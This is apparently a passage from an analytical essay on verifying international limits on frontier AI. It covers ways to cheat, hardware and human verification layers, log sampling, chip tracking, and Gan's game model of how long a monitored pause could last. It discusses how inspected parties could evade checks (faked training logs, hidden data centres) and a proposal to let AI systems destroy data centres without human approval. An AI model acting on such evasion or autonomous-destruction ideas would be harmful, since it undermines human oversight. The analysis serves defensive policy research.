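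The working paper covers only large-scale activity, which it defines as using thousands of high-end AI chips for several months. A much lower limit would affect ordinary consumers, because 100 high-end gaming cards have about as much computing power as 33 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) uses "compute threshold" to mean the amount of compute above which a violation becomes possible. A treaty with such a threshold would also have to list the chip types inspectors should track. The paper excludes consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors, and does not settle whether someone could use them to break the rules.

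Compute limits become less useful as algorithms improve. Suppose a treaty bans training runs that use more than 10,000 chips for three months, because a dangerous model takes that much today. If better algorithms halve the number of chips needed every year, 1,250 chips will be enough after three years, and a developer could train the same model without breaking the treaty. The parties could keep lowering the limit, but inspectors would then have to cover smaller and smaller data centres.

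Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably can't keep a given level of AI capability out of reach indefinitely. They would use it to oversee the most advanced systems, so that governments could understand new capabilities and prepare defences against them before many others had them. Limits on chip manufacturing could give governments more time, but would have major drawbacks.

### Four ways to cheat

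In the scheme that Baker and colleagues describe, developers and data-centre owners declare which chips they have and what they have done with them. An inspectee could then cheat in four ways:

- It gives a false account of its work, for example by declaring one model when it trained another.
- It declares its work truthfully, but the work breaks the rules and it hopes that nobody notices.
- It runs undeclared work in a declared data centre.
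- It runs the work in a data centre that it has hidden.

A violator needs only one of these and will choose the one least likely to be discovered. The inspector's chance of detecting a violation is therefore roughly the lowest of its chances for the four. An excellent test of declared models does little good if a government can easily hide a data centre.

Some rules need fewer checks. To enforce a cap on the number of chips a country may own, inspectors only have to make sure it has no hidden chips, and don't need to know what the chips compute. This avoids most of the secrecy problem but makes the whole treaty depend on finding hidden chips. A rule that a company must run the model it claims to run requires only a check for false declarations. A rule about everything a country trains and deploys requires checks for all four kinds of cheating.

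A ban on certain kinds of AI research would be harder still to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers scanning all requests to AI systems and all their outputs for signs of forbidden research. Many AI companies already use automatic classifiers to detect other prohibited uses, so extending these to forbidden research would be fairly easy. It would be much harder to prove to outside inspectors that the classifiers covered all of a company's systems.

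Even perfect verification only shows that a developer followed the rule as written. A model trained with less computation than the limit might still be dangerous, and a model can pass a safety test that measures the wrong thing. Baker and colleagues leave the separate problem of writing effective rules to other researchers.

### What the hardware could reveal

The working paper describes six layers of verification, three that rely on hardware and three that rely on people. Each layer could in principle guard against all four kinds of cheating.

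The first layer uses security features inside the AI chips. A chip with secure boot will run only approved system software. That software could log the chip's work and sign the log with a secret key, so an inspector could tell whether the log was genuine. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of a related feature, Confidential Computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on their data without showing each other the data. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot of confidential safety tests.

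This layer gives the clearest view of what a chip is doing, but it is the hardest to trust. In 2024, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in such security features from Intel and AMD. Under a treaty between the United States and China, each side might also have to rely on chips designed by the other's companies. Manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw in a finished chip, so its owners might have to replace it. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

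Manufacturers could also build chips that block forbidden work, or that slow down unless the inspector keeps renewing a licence. This would penalise violations automatically, which most arms treaties don't do. But few governments would want to depend on chips that a rival could switch off. One proposed safeguard is to require several parties to approve slowing or disabling a chip.

The second layer is network taps, which record a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers. Owners could add them to existing data centres, and both sides could check them for spying equipment beforehand. The amount of data is a problem, because servers can exchange around 100 gigabytes a second and a tap that stored everything would fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds. Taps between individual chips would reveal more, but engineers would have to redesign some of the most advanced parts of the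 system to fit them.

In 2025 Baker and colleagues considered it an unsolved problem to prove from this traffic that a cluster, a group of connected chips, had run only the declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) has since proposed a way to log a cluster's traffic. The logs would give inspectors raw evidence of what the chips did, but they would still need other tools to decide whether the work matched the declaration and obeyed the rules.

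The third layer uses sensors such as power meters to estimate how much work the chips have done. Inspectors compare this total with the declared work, and re-run parts of the declared work on computers they trust. The estimate is rough, because chips may run at anywhere from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent of their theoretical speed, depending on the task and software. If inspectors can account for 95 per cent of a data centre's work, a forbidden run that uses 2 per cent could be hidden in the rest. Greater precision may require millions of sensors, one on every chip. One sensor per server rack would be cheaper but less accurate.

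### What people could reveal

The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. All three rely on large projects being hard to keep secret. The technical papers on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini list 287, 529 and 1,254 contributors respectively, and probably leave out many people who build and maintain data centres.

A government might watch its engineers closely enough to stop them from contacting inspectors. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that employees take turns visiting a building run by the inspectors, each for the same length of time, so that the employer would not know who had reported something. During the visit, an employee could also compare the employer's declarations with what they had seen at work, and might expose a violation they had not been aware of.

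Suppose 50 people know about a forbidden run, and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one report is 22 per cent, just above the deterrence threshold of 20 per cent in the test ban example. If the government needs only ten people, the chance falls to 5 per cent, and it could fall further if the government chooses them for their loyalty. As AI systems take over more of the engineering, fewer people will need to know.

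Inconsistent answers in interviews might reveal a violation even if nobody means to report it. Better lie detectors would make interviews more effective, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could easily abuse them. Intelligence agencies already exist and don't need the inspectee's cooperation, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from them. However, an agency that wants to protect its sources may struggle to convince other governments of what it has found.

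Governments could start using these three layers at short notice, although nobody knows how well they would work. The hardware layers could probably still be circumvented until researchers make substantial progress. Baker and colleagues propose starting with development and pilot projects, then having leading security experts try to break the devices, and only then manufacturing them in large numbers. They give prices for parts of this work but no dates for the steps. Funding has been small for such a large task. Research on one family of tamper-resistant devices received $4.1 million in 2024, and funders announced another $2 million to $10 million for hardware mechanisms in 2025.

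### Checking a model without seeing it

A developer's most valuable secrets are its algorithms and its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Inspectors who could read the weights would give their government the kind of advantage that, in Coe and Vaynman's account, leads rivals to refuse inspections.

One solution is a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides help to guard. It could work as follows:

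1. The inspector supplies the computers and makes sure that nobody has tampered with them.
2. The inspectee controls the surrounding room and every connection to the outside.
3. The inspectee loads its model, and the computers run the inspector's tests on it.
4. Only a short answer, such as pass or fail, leaves the room.

The protection works because the answer is much smaller than the secret. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes if each parameter needs two bytes, which is far too much to smuggle out in a one-word answer. Longer answers would be riskier, because a few kilobytes could reveal an algorithm, although they would still be far too little for the weights of a large model.

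Short answers also make strange results harder to investigate, because an expert who wants to look more closely has to see more of the model. Baker and colleagues suggest using AI auditors, which could follow up on suspicious results and then have their memories wiped. They are unsure when AI systems will be reliable enough for this. Fixed tests avoid the problem, but whoever writes them has to anticipate every kind of cheating.

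A different method protects the records of what users have asked a model. The developer gives the inspector only a hash of each record, a short code calculated from it. If someone changes the record, its hash no longer matches. The inspector chooses hashes at random, without knowing what the records contain, and the developer has to keep those records for a later check. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing them would add around 0.01 per cent or less to the cost of running the model.

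Both sides have to trust the equipment, as with the information barriers proposed for weapons inspections. They could publish the designs so anyone could look for flaws, but this might also help a cheater. A compromise is to publish some of the checks and keep others secret.

### Sampling the work of a data centre

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips keep secure logs of what they compute during training. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and re-run random segments of the training to check whether the results matched those the developer had declared. They could do this without repeating the whole run or requiring the developer to reveal all of it.

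Matching results are not conclusive, because a developer might invent a consistent record of training that never took place. Later in 2023 Choi and colleagues tested some defences against this. For example, inspectors can require the training data to be in a random order, and check that each saved version of the model performs especially well on the data it was most recently trained on. Baker and colleagues consider these defences powerful, but warn that researchers have tested them only in limited experiments and that someone may find new ways around them.

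We can treat such a scheme as an inspection game. The inspectee decides whether to carry out a forbidden run and disguise it in the log as permitted work. The inspector decides how many segments to check and chooses them at random. Suppose the log contains 10,000 segments, of which 200 belong to the forbidden run. By the formula used earlier for checking seals, 149 checks give the inspector a 95 per cent chance of finding the run if every check is conclusive. If the inspector recognizes a forbidden segment only 30 per cent of the time, about 500 checks are needed. Checking the log can't reveal a run on undeclared chips, because the run isn't in the log.

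The next table also gives the number of checks for smaller forbidden runs. The last column is for an inspector that only wants to reach the deterrence threshold of 20 per cent.

| Forbidden segments out of 10,000 | Every check conclusive, 95% chance of detection | Checks work 30% of the time, 95% chance of detection | Checks work 30% of the time, 20% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 149 | 496 | 38 |
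| 100 | 296 | 984 | 75 |
| 50 | 582 | 1,939 | 149 |

Each time better algorithms halve the computation a forbidden model needs, the inspector has to make about twice as many checks. The number of checks also depends on what the inspectee stands to gain. If a forbidden model were worth nine times the penalty for being caught, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating would be 90 per cent instead of 20. Reaching that chance for a run of 200 segments would take 382 checks, if each check works 30 per cent of the time.

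Re-running 500 of 10,000 segments takes 5 per cent as much computation as the original work. For a data centre with 100,000 chips, that would require about 5,000 similar chips. A trusted cluster of that size could also train a large model, so both sides would presumably want to monitor it too.

Repeating a test, like repeating a search for a hidden site, is useless if the same disguise fools it every time. An inspector would do better to use several different tests, even if each is weaker.

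Honest developers can also fail a check. AI chips don't always produce exactly the same result twice, partly because the order in which they add numbers affects the rounding. If an honest segment fails one time in 1,000, an inspection with 500 checks has a 39 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Baker and colleagues think that developers can remove this variation with little overhead when they run a finished model. Training is harder to repeat exactly, although in some experiments the variation was small compared with the signs of cheating.

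When a finding is ambiguous, they suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation and then investigate the suspicious area more closely. If this doesn't settle the matter, inspectors could ask for more intrusive checks or, in extreme cases, demand that the inspected party switch off some of its chips during the investigation.

An inspector that samples logs has two advantages over the inspector in the month-long test ban game. First, it can still check January's work in June, provided that the log survives and June is soon enough to respond, so the inspectee can't wait until a quota has run out and then cheat safely. Second, the inspectee can count the checks, because it has to produce every segment the inspector selects. If the inspector has promised 500 checks, both sides will know whether it made them.

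### Chips that nobody has declared

To stop a government from assembling a hidden data centre, inspectors would have to know where nearly all AI chips are. Nvidia alone shipped almost 4 million data-centre chips in 2023, by one estimate. If inspectors could account for 99 per cent of these, almost 40,000 would still be unaccounted for, enough for several large clusters. Inspectors of large plutonium plants face the same problem, but chips are easier to track because each is a separate object that can carry its own serial number.

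Sampling works well for registered chips. Suppose the owners have declared 4 million chips but secretly moved 5,000 of them to another site. Inspectors who choose 2,396 chips at random and look for each one at its declared location have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. To reach the threshold of 20 per cent, they need to look for only 179. But a missing chip may have an innocent explanation. If clerical errors affect one chip in 10,000, inspectors who check 2,396 chips will find at least one such error about 21 per cent of the time.

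*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes ways to check where chips have gone after they are sold abroad. On-site inspections are well established but invasive. In a newer method that requires no visit, trusted servers at known locations send the chip a message and time its reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. The paper suggests that countries could first test such methods on export controls and later use them to verify AI agreements.

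Neither sampling nor timed messages would find a chip that was never on the register. Baker and colleagues propose tracking chips from the factory until their owners destroy them, but acknowledge that chips sold before the treaty would be hard to track. Satellite images, suppliers' records and inspections of suspicious buildings could help find hidden data centres. Baker and colleagues regard these methods only as supplements, because a government could build underground or spread its chips over many small sites. A hidden data centre would still need builders, suppliers and engineers, any of whom might report it.

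As with nuclear sites, checks on declared chips become less useful if the inspector can't deter the use of hidden ones. With the test ban payoffs and a one-in-seven chance of discovery, the inspectee can expect to gain 5.7 by using a hidden data centre. The log checks then only have to reduce the expected gain from cheating at the declared data centre to 5.7 or less, which takes eight conclusive checks for a run of 200 segments. If the inspector makes 149 checks, the other 141 add nothing to deterrence.

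That calculation treats the hidden data centre as free. If building it costs the inspectee 10, whether or not anyone finds it, a one-in-ten chance of discovery is enough to deter the inspectee from using it. Log checks then become useful again, because a government that has given up on hidden chips, or can't get enough of them, may still be tempted to cheat with its declared ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* predicts that violators will prefer monitored clusters because these are major sources of compute. Even incomplete chip tracking can therefore help, by making a secret cluster slower and more expensive to assemble.

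The one-in-seven chance is invented, and a real figure would be as hard to estimate as the chance of finding a secret nuclear plant. Much of the technical research doesn't address this problem. The fingerprinting method for cluster traffic doesn't deal with hidden chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* assumes that inspectors have already found and are monitoring the vast majority of AI chips. It acknowledges that its methods depend on what share of the relevant chips is monitored, and leaves that question to other researchers.

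### How close are the nuclear precedents?

In 2023 Baker compared the inspection of AI chips with three kinds of nuclear agreement: bans on acquiring weapons, limits on American and Russian forces, and test bans. The closest parallel is the bans on acquiring weapons, especially the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Like IAEA inspectors, AI chip inspectors would have to monitor both companies and governments, protect secrets, and track a country's entire stock of something with many peaceful uses.

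The strongest widely used verification system for each kind of agreement has had no known major failure. This is encouraging, but each system has faced at most a few known attempts at a serious violation, and successful violations may have gone undetected. Earlier systems did worse. The IAEA's original safeguards repeatedly missed secret nuclear sites, although outsiders discovered each programme, or the state abandoned it, before it produced a weapon. An AI treaty that inspected only declared data centres would also be liable to miss secret ones.

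Baker roughly estimated that inspecting AI chips would cost about the same as nuclear safeguards, or less. The estimate covers only large-scale AI development in data centres and assumes that people can't get around the rules with consumer chips. It excludes the cost of developing secure chips and any loss of computing speed. Baker thought more research could make both acceptable, but noted that governments then gave AI security a fairly low priority and would probably pay less for verification than they had in the nuclear case.

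All the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. Safeguards covered only research reactors before they covered all of a country's nuclear facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones. Baker therefore recommends starting with an incomplete system for AI and giving it legal powers that governments can extend quickly once they have the political will. In the nuclear case, the discovery of Iraq's secret programme created much of that political will.

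## How long could a verified pause in AI development hold?

Some proposals would have governments stop developing the most advanced AI for several years. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published one called Plan A. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it calls for delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. In the plan's scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause development in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume it in 2040. During the pause, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers may train models only in audited clusters.

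A verified pause fails if one side can secretly continue development and the other finds out too late to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this as a game between two countries and calculates how long both would want to keep the agreement, which is about 19 months in the main example.

### Two countries that inspect each other

One country, the leader, is six months ahead of the other, the follower. Each is both inspector and inspectee. The game covers the decisions at a single review date:

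1. The leader proposes a level of monitoring. If the follower refuses, both countries race.
2. If the follower accepts, both pay for the monitoring in advance. Each then decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to pause or secretly carry on.
3. If only one carries on, the monitoring may produce a finding. Findings arrive at random, at an average rate of m a month, and are public and always true.
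4. If a finding arrives within the response window, the country that paused decides whether to restart its own programme, which leads to a race. If no finding arrives in time, the violation becomes a breakout and gives the violator a decisive advantage.

Gan's model assigns survival a value of 1 and strategic control a value of 4. The two countries share control equally unless one of them breaks out. The chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do, and a catastrophe leaves both countries with neither survival nor control. Developing AI reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. Each country therefore has four possible payoffs.

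| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and the other doesn't respond | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both countries race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so both advance and get 1.0, although each would get 2.5 if both paused.

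The countries pay for monitoring before they choose, so neither can save money later by neglecting it. The game therefore assumes that they are committed to monitoring, just as an inspector must be committed to the inspection rule it announces.

### How much monitoring deters a breakout?

Let w be the response window in months. The chance that no finding arrives in that time is e^(−mw). A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if nothing arrives in time and 1.0 if the other side restarts, so it prefers to comply if

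3.2e^(−mw) + 1.0(1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5.

Subtracting 1 from both sides leaves 2.2e^(−mw) ≤ 1.5, and therefore

m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/w = 0.383/w.

At the start of the pause the follower's window is 12 months, so the monthly detection rate m has to be at least 0.032. At that minimum rate, a secret programme would run for an average of 31 months before anyone found it, and the chance of finding it within 12 months would be only 32 per cent.

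This is enough because, compared with compliance, a country loses 1.5 if its breakout is detected and gains only 0.7 if it succeeds. The deterrence threshold g/(g + f) from the test ban game is therefore 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5), which is also 32 per cent.

A breakout attempted at that threshold would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. The monitoring deters governments by making an attempt not worth the risk, so it offers little protection against one that tries anyway, perhaps because it values a breakout more than its rival thinks. To limit the chance of success to 10 per cent, the countries would need 0.19 findings a month, six times the threshold rate.

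The longer a breakout takes, the more chances inspectors have to detect it. In the test ban example, a one-in-seven chance each month of finding a hidden site was too low to deter, because the violation was over within the month. If a secret programme took twelve months, independent monthly searches with the same odds would have an 84 per cent chance of finding it.

### What will both countries pay?

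Monitoring costs each country 27m in the main example. Pausing together is worth 1.5 more to each than racing, so neither will pay for more than 1.5/27, or 0.056 findings a month. Deterrence takes 0.383/w. Both conditions can hold only if

w ≥ 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months.

Gan calls this the critical window. If the response window is shorter, the countries could still deter a breakout, but the monitoring would cost them more than the pause is worth.

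### Why the response window shrinks

In the model, the follower's response window is the time the follower would need to catch up with the paused leader, minus the time the leader would need to restart. The main example sets the restart time at zero.

The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, Gan's term for picking up methods from the leader. Diffusion closes about 10.6 per cent of the remaining gap each month. It provides 81 per cent of the follower's progress at first but slows as there is less left to learn, so the follower needs 12 months to close a six-month gap.

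During a pause, neither country's AI improves, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. After two years, a follower that broke the agreement could do its own research four times as fast as when the pause began. But the follower also relies on diffusion to catch up, and that would be no faster, so its catch-up time would fall by about half instead of three-quarters.

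| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings needed a month | Payoff from pausing, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

After 18.9 months, the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months. From then on, each country's payoff from a properly monitored pause would be lower than the 1.0 it gets from racing. The leader is still exactly as far ahead as on the first day, so comparing the two countries' best models would not reveal that the agreement was about to fail.

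A fixed deadline for detection therefore becomes too late as the pause continues. Detecting a breakout ten months after it begins is soon enough if it begins at the start of the pause, but if it begins a year later, the follower would already have overtaken the leader by the time it is detected.

### What moves the date?

The date depends heavily on the cost of monitoring and on how quickly a country can restart after a finding.

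| Monitoring cost | Restart at once | One month to restart | Two months to restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half (13.5) | Month 31.8 | Month 30.6 | Month 25.4 |
| Main example (27) | Month 18.9 | Month 14.8 | Month 10.9 |
| Double (54) | Never possible | Never possible | Never possible |

The proposed pause lasts 36 months. In the first row, a breakout begun after month 31.8 could not succeed before the scheduled restart, so the game no longer applies after that point. In the main example, each month of delay in restarting shortens the agreement by about four months. Keeping engineers and data centres ready to resume work could therefore be as useful as better inspections, although the other side might see this as a sign of cheating.

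The agreement also ends sooner when the rivals are more alike. In the next table, the follower is still six months behind but relies less on the leader's methods and more on its own research.

| Share of the follower's early progress from diffusion | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Agreement lasts until |
|---|---|---|
| 81% (main example) | 12.0 | Month 18.9 |
| 61% | 9.1 | Month 8.0 |
| 41% | 7.6 | Month 2.5 |
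| None | 6.0 | Never possible |
| None, with as much compute as the leader | 4.4 | Never possible |

Deterring the follower in the last row takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as deterring the one in the first. If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would be 3.45 months, and an agreement with the last-row follower could at least begin.

Two countries with equally capable AI have no gap to close, so a secret advance puts one of them ahead at once. In this case, Gan has to assume how large a lead would be decisive. If a decisive lead is 12 months of full-speed development, the agreement lasts until month 12.4. If it is six months, the agreement can never start.

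The agreement also ends sooner when the leader expects a larger share of control from a race. The main example assumes that each country would get half the control if both raced. If the leader would instead get 55 per cent, the agreement ends in month 10.8, and if it would get 60 per cent, in month 2.9. With a smaller expected share, the follower has less to gain from a pause that preserves its rival's advantage and more to gain from breaking out. Some commentators quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* similarly object that China would not accept a deal that kept it behind.

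The countries could make the pause last longer by agreeing to do equal amounts of safety research and letting inspectors verify it. In the main example the follower does less than the leader, which leaves more risk for both. Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause suggests that matching the leader's research would cut the chance of a catastrophe by 32 per cent. Applying that reduction to the game's 10 per cent risk raises the payoff from pausing from 2.5 to 2.6 and lowers the critical window to 5.44 months. The agreement then lasts until month 25.5 if checking the research adds nothing to the cost of monitoring. Any extra cost makes the agreement end sooner, and an increase of about 27 per cent would cancel the gain.

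### Would the other side really restart?

By the time a violation is reported, the country that paused has already paid for the monitoring, so that cost doesn't affect its choice. It restarts development because its payoff is 1.0 from racing and 0.6 from waiting. Iklé calls this kind of response a restorative measure. The prospect of a restart deters violations here because both countries value the pause much more than the race.

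Gan gives a general condition. A restart is credible if

(1 − p₂)χZ > (c − d) + (p₂ − p₁)Y.

The left-hand side is the share of control the country recovers by racing (χZ), multiplied by the chance of surviving the race. The right-hand side is the extra cost of development (c − d) plus the added risk to survival multiplied by Y, the value of survival. In the example, the left side is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and the right side is 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8.

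The condition fails if a race is dangerous enough. The game uses a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe, but in the AI Futures Project scenario from which Gan takes many of the other inputs, a race from the start of the pause has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. With the 80 per cent figure and the game's other values unchanged, restarting would be worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 = −0.2 and waiting at least 0, so the leader would rather be overtaken than race. A follower that knew this could break out openly, and no amount of monitoring would deter it.

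Gan finds that the threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months, because safety research gradually makes a race less deadly. The agreement can then hold until month 10.4. But something else, perhaps a shared fear of the technology, would have to keep both sides from breaking the pause for the first six months.

In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28 per cent risk, the threat to end the pause is credible from the first day, but the countries gain less by avoiding a race. They would pay for enough monitoring only until month 0.1, or until month 5.3 if monitoring cost half as much. A government that publicizes the dangers of a race may therefore build support for a pause but make its own threat to end the pause less credible.

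### How reliable is the 19-month figure?

Gan describes the date as a boundary for the chosen inputs, not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. Small changes in the inputs would move it. If an unanswered breakout were worth 3.5 instead of 3.2, the critical window would rise to 9.2 months and the agreement would end in about month 10. If it were worth 4, the critical window would be 12.5 months and the agreement could never start. Gan says no evidence guides the values for survival and control that these payoffs come from.

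If AI takes 36 months instead of 18 to progress from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field, the date moves only from month 18.9 to month 19.1. The growth of compute has a much larger effect. If compute doubles every three months instead of every six, the date comes forward to month 10.9.

The model also assumes that a country gains a decisive advantage as soon as it overtakes the paused leader. In Gan's simulation, a follower that starts cheating on the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and still reaches the final level of capability first. This breakout is therefore decisive only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a government could use it to disable its rival's programme.

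The leader might also break out. Gan holds the follower's time to respond constant at 12 months, although the leader would be adding chips too. If that time shrinks and 12 months of full-speed progress would give the leader a decisive advantage, the agreement ends in month 12.4.

The benefits of the pause are also uncertain. In the simulation, a joint 24-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 7 per cent if the danger ends once the first country reaches the final level of capability. If the second country's development remains dangerous until it reaches that level too, the same pause leaves the risk at 79 per cent.

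The game has no false findings, and adding them could rule out an agreement. Suppose a false finding occurs about once in 16 years and always restarts the race. The chance of at least one in a 36-month pause is about one in six, which reduces the value of cooperating from 2.5 to about 2.25. The critical window then rises to just over 12 months, so the agreement cannot begin. Governments would want to investigate a finding before acting on it, but each month of investigation would shorten the response window. O'Neill's doubt that a government would act on an accusation it did not believe also applies here.

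The model accounts for the money and effort that monitoring takes but not for the risk that inspections will expose military secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. It also treats each review date separately, although two governments that expected the pause to collapse in month 19 would value it less in month 12 and might abandon it sooner. Gan points out that repeated renewals could also help, because a government that expects to keep dealing with its rival has more to lose by cheating.

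Gan's working paper has not been peer reviewed. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, and takes responsibility for the results. The deterrence condition and the critical window are easy to check by hand, but the catch-up times come from the simulation and take more work to reproduce.

### Would Plan A last until 2040?

Plan A's pause would last five years, more than three times as long as the agreement in Gan's main example. But compute grows fourfold a year in that example, and more slowly during Plan A's pause. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, quotes the plan's figures, which work out at roughly fivefold growth a year from 2030 to 2033 and then between 26 and 100 per cent a year from 2034 to 2040. The agreement in Gan's example fails when compute has grown about ninefold, which would take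 between three and nine and a half years at Plan A's later growth rates. The comparison is rough, partly because Gan's pause begins at a lower level of AI capability, but it suggests that a five-year pause isn't clearly too long.

Davidson worries about compute growth throughout the 2030s, not only during the pause. Plan A starts restricting software progress in about 2030, but the world's compute still grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Plan A estimates that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, would go about five times as fast with ten times as much compute. An explosion that would have taken a year without the plan could therefore take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. With a response window of two weeks, deterrence in Gan's game would require 0.83 findings a month, 15 times as many as either country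 would pay for.

Plan A would also narrow the gap between the two countries. According to Davidson, China would nearly catch up with the United States in compute, and developers would have to publish their algorithms. In Gan's model, rivals have less time to respond when the gap between them is smaller.

Plan A proposes deterring a breakout through "mutually assured compute destruction" rather than the threat of restarting a race. Each country would keep its data centres where the other could destroy them, and would destroy the other's if it detected a breakout. Davidson doubts that a government would carry out this threat, since it could race its rival instead of setting off a response that would destroy both sides' data centres, chip factories and much of their industry. Gan's condition for a credible restart points to the same problem. Davidson suggests making the threat more believable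 by letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval, but a single false finding could then lead to the destruction of much of the world economy.

His main alternative is to stop expanding compute and let capabilities grow slowly through better software. In Gan's model, the follower's catch-up time would then stay at 12 months for as long as both sides kept to the agreement. The model leaves out the main drawback, that new software can leak to a hidden project. In comments on *Additional research for Plan A*, a member of the plan's team defends the plan's approach on the grounds that algorithms, unlike compute, spread to secret projects.

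Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, reports the team's estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips and that a hidden project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Gan's follower needs only a year because it uses its ordinary computing resources and only has to catch up with a paused rival. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a commenter who writes as one of the team puts the chance that a hidden project reaches top-expert AI undetected before 2040 at about 10 per cent, and the chance that the deal dissolves or badly degrades by then at about 50 per cent. The team seems to think that governments are more likely to give up the agreement than to lose to a cheat, which makes it even more important that they continue to find the pause worthwhile.

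### What other models of AI races assume

Some models reach a much more pessimistic conclusion because of how they define the payoffs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), for instance, measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. It concludes that any country that pauses alone becomes less secure, so both countries reduce safety work to the minimum. But this measure leaves out any catastrophe that would hurt both countries, so neither has a reason to value joint restraint.

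*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose whether to race or pause, where racing carries a 15 per cent risk of losing control of a superintelligence. If the loss would be small compared with the prize for winning safely, only a race is stable. If the loss would be large enough, both states pause out of self-interest. In between, a joint race and a joint pause are both stable in some cases, and in others the leader pauses while the state behind keeps racing. The model does not include verification, so it shows when states would want a pause but not how they could rely on one.

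*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a game in which players are either always safe or always unsafe. If the chance that unsafe development ends in disaster is below about 51.5 per cent, the only equilibrium is for both players to be unsafe. If it is above about 92 per cent, the only equilibrium is for both to be safe. Between the two figures, each player does best by choosing the same strategy as the other.

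Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two competing AI firms would slow down without a treaty. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and once either firm's AI gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 10 per cent a year if they developed AI at full speed, and safety knowledge improves at 40 per cent of that speed. Profits would then grow 6 percentage points a year faster if both firms raced than if both kept pace with safety knowledge, so both do better by keeping pace if racing carries an average disaster risk of more than about 6 per cent a year.

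That doesn't guarantee they will pace, because one of them might do better still by racing alone. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, and pacing is the only one when it is high. At intermediate risk, either can be an equilibrium. Even very fast progress on safety doesn't remove the racing equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

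Gan's game also has two equilibria. If a country expects its rival to cheat, it does better to advance than to pause, however good the monitoring is. Verification therefore makes a joint pause possible but can't ensure that both countries choose it. Each still has to expect the other to comply, which may be hard if both have spent years preparing to race.

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's main model don't need inspectors because they see each other's capabilities and can respond at once. Pacing is harder to sustain when new capabilities stay hidden until release, since a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also evaluates agreements by the head start a defecting country would gain. A simple model in the paper suggests that good verification would make an agreement more stable by keeping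 that head start small.

In an older model by Armstrong and colleagues, as Roussel and colleagues summarize it, knowing too much about a rival's progress instead increases the danger, because developers cut back on safety to stay ahead. The results probably differ because, as Fudenberg and Koh note, Armstrong's developers make a single decision that they can't revise. Learning that a rival is close behind may tempt them to take more risks, but they can't stop together or threaten a response if the other side starts again.

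## What should an AI treaty take from these models, and where does the comparison fail?

Inspection games are more useful for deciding how to organize a treaty's inspections than for deciding how many it needs, because the number depends on payoffs that nobody can measure. Several of their results could be written into an AI treaty, but each depends on an assumption that negotiators would have to check.

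### Random inspections without a quota

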